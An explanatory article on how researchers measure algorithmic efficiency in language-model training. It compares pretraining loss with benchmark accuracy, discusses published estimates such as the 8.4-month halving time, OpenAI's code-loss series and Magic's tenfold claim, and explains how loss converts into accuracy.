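# Loss versus downstream task metrics in measuring algorithmic efficiency

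## What algorithmic efficiency is and what has to be held equal

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency is the performance that a training method obtains per unit of computation. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much computation an older method and a newer one need to reach it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call one method two times better than another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses nearly the same definition but also counts savings in inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model. Studies of training efficiency leave out inference compute.

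The definition depends on what "the same performance" means. It could mean that two models predict text equally well, answer the same number of exam questions correctly, or get the same overall score across dozens of tests. Models that match on one of these measures may differ greatly on another.

### The quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, it usually covers pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. A common approximation for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2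 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Everything after pretraining, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, is called post-training.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average over every token in the test text. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The loss is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity".

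A downstream task is something people use a model for, or test it on, after pretraining, such as answering exam questions or fixing code. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test items that the model gets right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with roughly 16,000 questions, random guessing among four options yields about 25%. Since no model can exceed 100%, a benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability.

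Composite scores are meant to get around that limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits one capability number per model, plus a difficulty and a slope per benchmark, to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Predicted accuracy is an S-shaped function of slope × (capability − difficulty), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, uses this approach with rescaled numbers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

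None of these units converts directly into another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare gains such as ten per cent more accuracy on a mathematics benchmark and ten per cent lower perplexity by expressing both in training compute.

### The shifted curve

Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of model several times, with the same recipe and different budgets, and plots performance against the logarithm of training compute. The resulting curve is a scaling law. For loss, a widely used version is

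L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D are parameters and tokens as before, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. The last two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. E, the irreducible loss, stays however large they become, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Loss therefore falls along a flattening curve. Accuracy on a single benchmark tends to rise in an S-shape, and composite capability rises in something close to a straight line.

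A better method reaches each level of performance with less compute, which moves the curve to the left. Since the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a sideways distance on it is a ratio. The ratio between the old and new curves at a chosen level of performance is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Train a model without the improvement, using compute C, and measure its performance.
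2. Train one with the improvement, using the same C, and measure the higher performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If an old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and a method two years newer needs 2.5 × 10²¹, the efficiency gain is a factor of 4. Given the full 10²² FLOP, the newer method would reach a loss that the old one could reach only with 4 × 10²² FLOP. That 4 × 10²² is the run's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain over a reference method. Epoch AI's newsletter guide to the subject describes the gain in both ways, as equal capability for less compute or as more capability for equal compute.

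Ho, Denain and colleagues model capability as a linear function of log compute, k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return to scaling and b represents the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb while k stays fixed, the compute needed to reach any given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The same Δb implies a larger efficiency gain when k is smaller, so an error in k produces an error in the estimated rate of efficiency improvement.

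### Rates per year

A fourfold gain over two years is a twofold gain per year, because yearly factors multiply. A gain of G over t years gives a yearly factor of G^(1/t). Many papers instead report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for fixed performance falls by half. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), and a yearly factor of r corresponds to a halving time of 12 × ln 2 / ln r months. Economists often prefer the continuous rate, ln r.

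| Less compute needed per year | Halving time | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 0.69 |
| 2.69× | 8.4 months | 0.99 |
| 2.83× | 8 months | 1.04 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 1.10 |
| 4× | 6 months | 1.39 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 2.30 |

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for fixed language-modelling performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the central figure as a rate of 0.99 per year. This is a continuous rate, so it means efficiency grows by a factor of 2.69 each year, not by 99%. The interval converts to factors of about 1.8 to 6.3 per year.

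Similar rates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that they describe three different things. One of them concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

### Gains that depend on scale

So far the new curve has been parallel to the old one, with the same gain at every budget. But if the new curve is steeper, the gap widens as the budget grows, and the improvement is more valuable to someone with a large budget.

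With power laws the effect is easy to derive. Let the loss above the irreducible part be a·C^(−p) under the old method and a′·C^(−q) under the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the compute saved gives a gain of

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

where C is what the old method spends. If p and q are equal, C drops out and the gain is a constant. If q is larger, the gain grows without limit as compute grows. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, say, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.5.

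*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much compute two architectures needed to reach a given loss. One was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017, and the other was the Transformer, which replaced it. All the models were small, with at most 29 million parameters. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching a loss of 3.4, and 29 times more efficient at reaching the harder threshold of 2.5. The gain from the Transformer therefore depends on the loss or compute budget at which it is measured.

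A yearly rate has the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models trained on exponentially growing budgets, all using a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2, with zero yearly growth, when measured against an ordinary Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only while the training budget is big enough to exploit them. If the budget in that model is fixed, capability eventually stops rising however good the algorithms get.

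Most published rates still assume parallel curves. Ho and colleagues say in the Rosetta Stone paper that progress could change k as well as b, but that they lacked the data to test this.

### Data, and the rest of what must match

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress cover much more than architectures and optimizers. Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. They take the improvement in performance, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and call the remainder algorithmic progress, much as economists attribute to productivity the growth that labour and capital don't explain. The remainder therefore includes gains from better training data. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, for instance, cannot separate the effects of cleaner data from those of algorithms that make better use of the same data.

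Data may account for a large share of algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han (2026) reached a similar view in *pretraining progress is mostly data* by comparing model recipes and datasets from 2019 onwards. Epoch AI now prefers the term "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data, and thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. Most of the literature still uses the older term, and efficiency gains under either name normally include data.

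A difference in compute counts as a gain in efficiency only if other things are equal. When the metric is loss, the models must first be tested on the same text, because a model may have a low loss on one corpus and a high loss on another. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) meets this condition by using OpenAI's evaluations of 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out code.

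The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the loss per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, for a total negative log-probability of 600. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens and the other cuts it into 240 longer ones, the losses are 2.0 and 2.5 per token, although neither model predicts the passage better. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this concern about the OpenAI series, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

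Task scores avoid the tokenizer problem, but they can change with the prompt, the software around the model and the compute allowed for each answer, even when training compute stays the same.

For the compute comparison to be fair, the old method also has to use its budget well. Otherwise the new method will seem better than it is, so Davidson and colleagues require both methods to be trained optimally. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, is harder to handle. The usual count covers only the small model's training, so part of the apparent efficiency comes from compute that someone else already used to train the large model.

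### Loss or task score

Even with all of this held equal, researchers must still choose a measure, and that choice has lately become a practical matter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers and a basis for shared safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it, and points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of how much progress loss can miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

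Comparing published numbers will not show whether the yearly factor changes when a task score replaces loss. Studies also differ in which models they include, what curve they fit and how they estimate compute, and any of these may cause a difference between two rates.

The rate of algorithmic progress affects forecasts of when an organisation will be able to train a model with a given capability. Suppose the capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today and the organisation has 10²³ FLOP available. If the compute required falls threefold each year, the organisation can train the model in a little over four years. If it falls tenfold each year, that takes two years. Published estimates vary more widely than this, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times per year. According to the same paper, governments that regulate training runs above a compute threshold would have to keep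 lowering it as dangerous models took less compute to train, and at some point small clusters that nobody monitors would be enough. Such thresholds are meant to track what a model can do, so a rate measured in loss is a safe guide for setting them only if models with equal loss have roughly equal ability at the relevant tasks.

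## Rates measured by pretraining loss

The estimates of algorithmic progress that cover the longest periods use pretraining loss, partly because researchers published perplexities on shared test texts long before they tested language models on exam-style benchmarks. A network from 2012 and a Transformer from 2023 can therefore be compared on the same scale.

Loss also changes smoothly as a model improves, because every token in the test text adds a graded penalty. A small improvement may not change any answers on an exam, where chance also matters more. A model that gets half of 500 questions right has a sampling error of about two percentage points. When Patel and Han compared small models by benchmark scores, the results were so noisy that they repeated training runs with different random seeds.

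Exam-style benchmarks are especially unreliable for base models, which have had no post-training. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a coding-agent startup, points out that these models' answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Loss on held-out text avoids this problem.

Loss fits scaling laws well, and most estimates of compute-equivalent gain depend on such a fit. To work out how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one, researchers often have to extrapolate the older method's loss curve beyond the budgets anyone has tested. Kaplan adds that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

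### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

For their 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both taken from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models came with everything the analysis needed, namely a test perplexity, a publication date, a parameter count and the size of the training set. To these they fitted the usual scaling law with a clock added:

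L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods shrink the two terms. Of the constants, only A and B differ between test texts. The preferred version leaves out the irreducible loss E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data and made little difference to the result.

The halving time for compute follows from the fitted constants. The parameters needed for a given loss halve every (α/a) · ln 2 years, and the data needed halve every (β/b) · ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add. For example, if the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

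Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and ranked them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those predictions. Pooling the ten best versions gave nearly the same central value, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to yearly factors from 256 down to 1.6.

The central estimate is therefore much more certain than its margins. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the pooled estimate implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute, or a factor of 3.0 per year. The difference between halving times of 7.8 and 8.4 months changes the nine-year total by a factor of about two. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain that large in their data. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to show one.

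Small changes in loss correspond to large changes in compute, which makes the estimate sensitive to error. In the same study, the Transformer lowered the reducible loss by only 4.6%, which was equivalent to using 7.2 times more compute. At that ratio, a year of progress at 2.69 times per year lowers the loss by about 2.4%. For a model with a perplexity of 20, this lowers perplexity by about 7%.

Compute budgets grew while methods improved, so it is hard to separate their effects with a statistical fit. Suppose each doubling of compute truly lowers the logarithm of the loss by 0.04, a year of better methods lowers it by 0.06, and budgets double twice a year. The total fall is 0.14 a year, and the true efficiency gain is 2^(0.06/0.04), or 2.8 times per year. Now suppose the fitted effect of a doubling is 0.03. Compute then accounts for only 0.06 of the yearly fall, which leaves 0.08 for methods,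 and the estimated gain becomes 2^(0.08/0.03), or 6.3 times per year. In this example, underestimating the effect of compute by a quarter more than doubles the estimated yearly gain.

Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that an error of this general kind had inflated the estimate. As Gundlach and colleagues summarise it, a model's compute is correlated with its measured efficiency, and correcting for the resulting bias may cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Such a bias makes progress look too fast if the small models in a sample tend to have better methods than large models of the same year, because compute then looks less valuable than it is, as in the example above. Progress looks too slow if the large models have the better methods. Dividing the total of 22,000 by ten would lower the yearly factor only from 3.0 to about 2.4.

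### Rebuilding the gain from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one innovation at a time. They trained small models instead of fitting a curve to published ones.

They began with ablations, changing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. They varied the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer), the encoding of word order, the normalization of signals between layers, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters). Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as their LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Combining the improvements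 reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overstate the total gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with four components returned to their early forms, and a single-layer LSTM at several sizes to see whether the gaps between them changed with scale. The two Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM improved more slowly, so its disadvantage grew from 7.9 times at the easier loss threshold to 29 times at the stricter one. For the same reason, they estimated the disadvantage at about 77 times for 2017 compute budgets.

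The other gain that depended on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" paper showed that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but increasingly different results for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets, within the range of 2 to 4 that Ho and colleagues had calculated.

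When extended to 2023 compute budgets, the gains combine to a factor of 3,360. Moving from the LSTM to a Transformer sized by the 2020 rule accounts for a factor of 352, and the new division of the budget accounts for 3.7. Everything else, including mixture of experts, accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.6. For mixture of experts, they took a factor of 2 from the literature before adjusting for overlap. They left out better tokenizers (about 1.7 times) and better data (up to 3 times) because they considered those estimates too uncertain.

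A factor of 3,360 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 per year. The factor of 22,000 is equivalent to 2.5 per year over the same period, but 3.0 per year over the nine years to which Ho and colleagues applied it. Part of the apparent disagreement about yearly rates therefore comes from different starting dates.

The two studies differ far more on the Transformer itself. Ho and colleagues estimate an efficiency gain of 7.2 times, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate 352 times. Much of the difference comes from their formulas. Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer multiplies the reducible loss by the same constant at every size, so their estimate barely changes with compute, from 6.6 times at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues let the slope of loss against compute differ between the two architectures, and extended both lines far beyond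 their largest model, which had 29 million parameters. Across eight orders of magnitude of compute, an error of 0.05 in the exponent of the gain would change the estimate by a factor of 2.5. Their experiments are good evidence that the gain grows with compute, but much weaker evidence for its exact size at 2023 budgets.

If the gap does widen, part of the yearly rate comes from growing compute budgets. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1 times per year. If an innovation's gain over the old method rises with the cube root of compute, efficiency will appear to grow 1.6 times per year even without further innovation. The rate therefore depends on the reference model, and a laboratory with a small, fixed budget has seen slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at low compute below 100 times, which is at most 1.5 times per year over the eleven years.

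### Making losses comparable

All of these estimates require the losses to measure the same thing, and published losses often don't. Tokenizers are the easiest difference to correct. Researchers can divide the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes, which no tokenizer can change:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

In the earlier example, one tokenizer cuts a passage into 300 tokens and another cuts it into 240, with losses of 2.0 and 2.5 per token, so the total loss is 600 for both models. If the passage is 1,200 bytes long, both score 600 / (0.693 × 1,200), or 0.72 bits per byte. This figure is also a compression rate, because a program using either model's predictions could store the passage in about 0.72 bits for each byte of the original, instead of the usual eight.

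Context length is harder to correct for after the fact. A model given the previous 2,000 tokens has more information for predicting the next one than a model given 100, and Transformers use long contexts better than older networks do. Evaluators also split long texts into windows in different ways. If the windows don't overlap, the model has to predict the first words of each with almost no context, which raises its average loss. Ho and colleagues' sample includes results from a mix of these practices. They concede that researchers may have moved over time to practices that give lower perplexity, but they consider the fall in perplexity too large for that to explain. Their core result also changed little when they varied how they handled tokenizers and context length.

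A model that has memorised leaked test text will have a low loss on it, even if the model is no better at predicting new text. Any public text may end up in a training set, so Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested models only on text written after their training data ended.

Post-training a model to answer questions in a chat tends to make it worse at predicting ordinary text, so researchers have to measure pretraining loss on the base model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders depend on what the companies publish.

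Even when models are tested on the same private text, differences in their training data can distort a comparison of their losses. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily using its compute better in general. For this reason, Patel and Han did not compare models trained on different datasets by their loss on one text. The section "Better training data and the gains that loss does not register" covers how much of the measured progress comes from data.

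### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a private sample of the company's own code. He considers pretraining essentially the training of a compressor, and thinks progress in compression is the key to understanding advances in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. They cannot be compared with the far higher perplexities in the older studies, because code is more repetitive than prose and the tokenizers differ.

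The series falls unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. Perplexity fell by about 2% per year in the first period and 14% per year in the second.

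This does not show a sevenfold rise in algorithmic progress, because the comparison holds the test text and the company fixed but not the training compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger compute budgets. The chart does make it unlikely that OpenAI simply carried on as before. Under an ordinary scaling law, if budgets grow by a constant factor each year and methods improve at a constant rate, each year's fall in loss should be a little smaller than the last. A steeper fall requires faster growth in compute, faster improvement in methods, or training data closer to the test text.

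One explanation is that delayed progress arrived all at once. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, which fits the dates well, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then scaled up quickly with compute it already had. If gw is right, the slope understates the pace of OpenAI's research before 2026 and overstates it afterward, so a line through the whole period would be a better guide than either slope. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, but the published losses alone cannot confirm it.

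Others question the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the shape of the curve. The author doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Ord has also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would exaggerate their progress on a test made of code. Ivanov's results ease this concern somewhat. He measured 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, adjusting the losses for tokenizers, and the three sets of results correlated strongly. However, individual datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI's test consists of one company's code. The losses may not have been corrected for the tokenizer change before GPT-4o, but this matters less here because the steep part of the curve begins almost two years later.

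The break also seems to be missing from other measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no corresponding change in trend. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, a skill that single-token prediction tests do not capture. If they are right, the same models could show sharply accelerating progress when measured by loss and steady progress when measured by capability, without either measurement being wrong.

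Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Comparing its level with OpenAI's is not very informative unless both companies measured loss on the same text and adjusted for their tokenizers. The direction and pace of change within each company's curve are more informative.

### Magic's tenfold claim

Magic's result is closer to a measurement of efficiency because the company published training compute along with loss. In September 2026, it announced that its pretraining method was more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models. This is the company's own claim, and it rests partly on private test sets.

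Magic trained models with its latest recipe at several compute budgets, drew a scaling curve through the results, and read off the compute at which the curve reached each rival model's loss. It measured loss in bits per byte and estimated every model's compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters active on each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has about 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its loss on private code was 0.202 bits per byte, which Magic's curve reaches with 1/48 of the compute.

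The multiplier varies widely with the text and the rival:

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Recent research papers | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Computer science papers only | 120× | 108× | 69× |
| Mathematics papers only | 21× | 16× | 22× |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127× | 58× | 15× |

Against DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, the same recipe is 21 times more efficient on mathematics papers and 120 times more efficient on computer science papers. Magic favoured software and AI research when choosing its training data and gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. One would expect that choice to produce the pattern in the table, which a single "efficiency" multiplier does not show.

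Magic took more care over leakage than most. It removed test documents that shared a 96-character stretch with its training data, and it extracted the text of the test papers with different software than it used for training, so that its model would not benefit from familiar formatting. It could not check what its rivals had trained on, but any leakage there would have made Magic's lead look smaller.

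Measurement error could still shift the multipliers considerably. On private code, Magic's own loss fell only from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte when it raised the budget tenfold, so an error of 0.002, about 1% of the loss, would change a multiplier by a factor of nearly 1.8. Such errors are a practical concern because Magic found faults in some of the software for running the open models. It asked another company, Fireworks, to check the rivals' results. An error of this size would still leave a multiplier of 48 above ten.

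Comparing against a different rival could shrink the lead. Magic says two newer models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, appear to be 2.5 and 3.3 times more efficient than Kimi K2. If those figures carry over to private code, the 31-fold lead over Kimi K2 falls to about 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark. The 6ND formula leaves out the compute used for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, and for generating training text.

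These multipliers are not yearly rates, since they compare methods in use at about the same time. Magic reports that its own recipes improved 505-fold between late 2024 and September 2026, or roughly thirty times per year. But it estimates that the recipe it started from was 5.6 to 24 times less efficient than the three rivals in the table. Much of the improvement was therefore catching up, and a company that had started from the best open methods would have recorded a far lower rate. Magic also found that many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for large ones. It now tests each change on three models whose budgets span a factor of 100, and keeps it only if the fitted curve suggests that the gain will last at scale.

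## How loss turns into benchmark accuracy

Loss and benchmark scores both come from the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. When evaluators give a base model a multiple-choice exam, they usually don't have it write anything. Their software computes how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question, counts the most probable option as the model's answer, and awards a mark if that option is correct. Between pretraining loss and the final score lie several conversions, which link five quantities:

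1. the average loss on general text
2. the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions
3. the probability of each correct answer
4. the size of that probability relative to those of the wrong answers
5. accuracy

### From general text to a mark

The general loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose mathematics makes up 5% of the test tokens. The average could fall by 0.01 because the loss on mathematics fell by 0.2 and nothing else changed, or because everything except mathematics improved by about 0.01. The two resulting models would have the same general loss but would probably score very differently on a mathematics exam. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this averaging as one reason loss on held-out text predicts task performance imperfectly.

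Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pointed out another reason why models with the same training loss may differ in their loss on a benchmark answer. If the training corpus contains nothing like the benchmark question, the loss on its answer depends on how well the model generalises, which may vary with model size.

A model gives an answer a probability of e^(−loss), where the loss is summed over the answer's tokens. For a single question, the loss and the probability can each be calculated from the other, but the relationship is not linear. A fall in loss from 4 to 3 raises the probability from 2% to 5%, while a fall from 1 to 0 raises it from 37% to 100%. Across many questions, the average loss does not determine the probabilities. A model with a loss of 0.7 on each of two questions gives both correct answers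 a probability of about 50%. Another model with losses of 0.1 and 1.3 has the same average loss, but its probabilities are 90% and 27%.

Comparing the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong answers discards much more information. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) give the example of a four-option question where the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other 0.6 is split evenly among the wrong options, at 0.2 each, and wrong if it all falls on one of them, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same.

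They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the available options. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

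Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of the two was close to overtaking the correct answer. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), larger models assigned higher probability to the wrong options as well as the right ones, and accuracy rose when the gap between the two widened.

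The last conversion, from rank to score, discards the margin by which the correct answer leads. A correct answer with a probability of 26%, narrowly ahead of three other options, gets the same score as one with 99%.

### Floor, slope and ceiling

Accuracy usually follows an S-curve as loss falls, just as it does when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It starts at the level of random guessing, which is 25% with four options. A model can get much better at predicting text, and even at predicting the right answers, while still giving a wrong option the highest probability on most questions.

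To compare benchmarks with different floors, researchers rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

If accuracy is rescaled so that the random-guessing floor is 0 and a perfect score is 1, a score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 0.2. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimated the floor for each benchmark by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores.

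The slope in the middle of the accuracy curve depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the correct answers become more probable than the wrong ones at about the same amount of compute, and accuracy climbs steeply. If some are easy and others hard, accuracy climbs over a wider range of compute.

The ceiling is often below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. If 60 questions out of 1,000 are mislabelled, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. Near that level, sampling error is about 0.8 percentage points, so scores of 92.5% and 93.5% hardly distinguish two models, however much their losses differ.

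Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, write the whole curve as

accuracy = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b·log₁₀ C)))

where C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, y₀ + H is the ceiling, and a and b set the position and steepness of the climb. The same fall in loss can therefore add many points or none, which also affects yearly rates measured by accuracy.

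### Answers that must match exactly

Some benchmarks offer no options. The model has to write the answer, and it gets a mark only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens is right with probability pⁿ. For ten tokens:

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
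| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Benchmark accuracy rises by only 11 points between the first and third rows, where expected errors fall from five to two, but by 55 points between 0.90 and 0.99, where they fall by less than one.

The formula comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). It treats tokens as independent, which they acknowledge is not really true, but it reproduces the general shape of published results.

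It also shows how accuracy should change with compute. Suppose the loss per answer token follows a power law, k·C^(−α). Then

accuracy = e^(−n·k·C^(−α))

When plotted against the logarithm of compute, this curve is steepest where accuracy is 1/e, or about 37%. With α = 0.3, a model with a hundredth of the compute needed for 37% would score about 2%, and one with a thousandth would score about 0.04%. On a test of a few hundred questions, a model with 0.04% accuracy would almost certainly get every question wrong.

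A longer answer moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. Reaching the same accuracy on n tokens as on one takes n^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 2,150 times as much for ten tokens and α = 0.3. The same skill could therefore take three orders of magnitude more compute to appear on one test than on another, just because the first requires longer answers.

### Apparent emergence

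This bears on an older dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported a large jump in arithmetic performance between a model with 13 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected many such cases and listed the scale at which each ability appeared. Three-digit addition, for example, appeared at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and addition with four or five digits at 3.1 × 10²³. If abilities do appear suddenly, they can't be predicted from smaller models, and a smooth fall in loss is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do.

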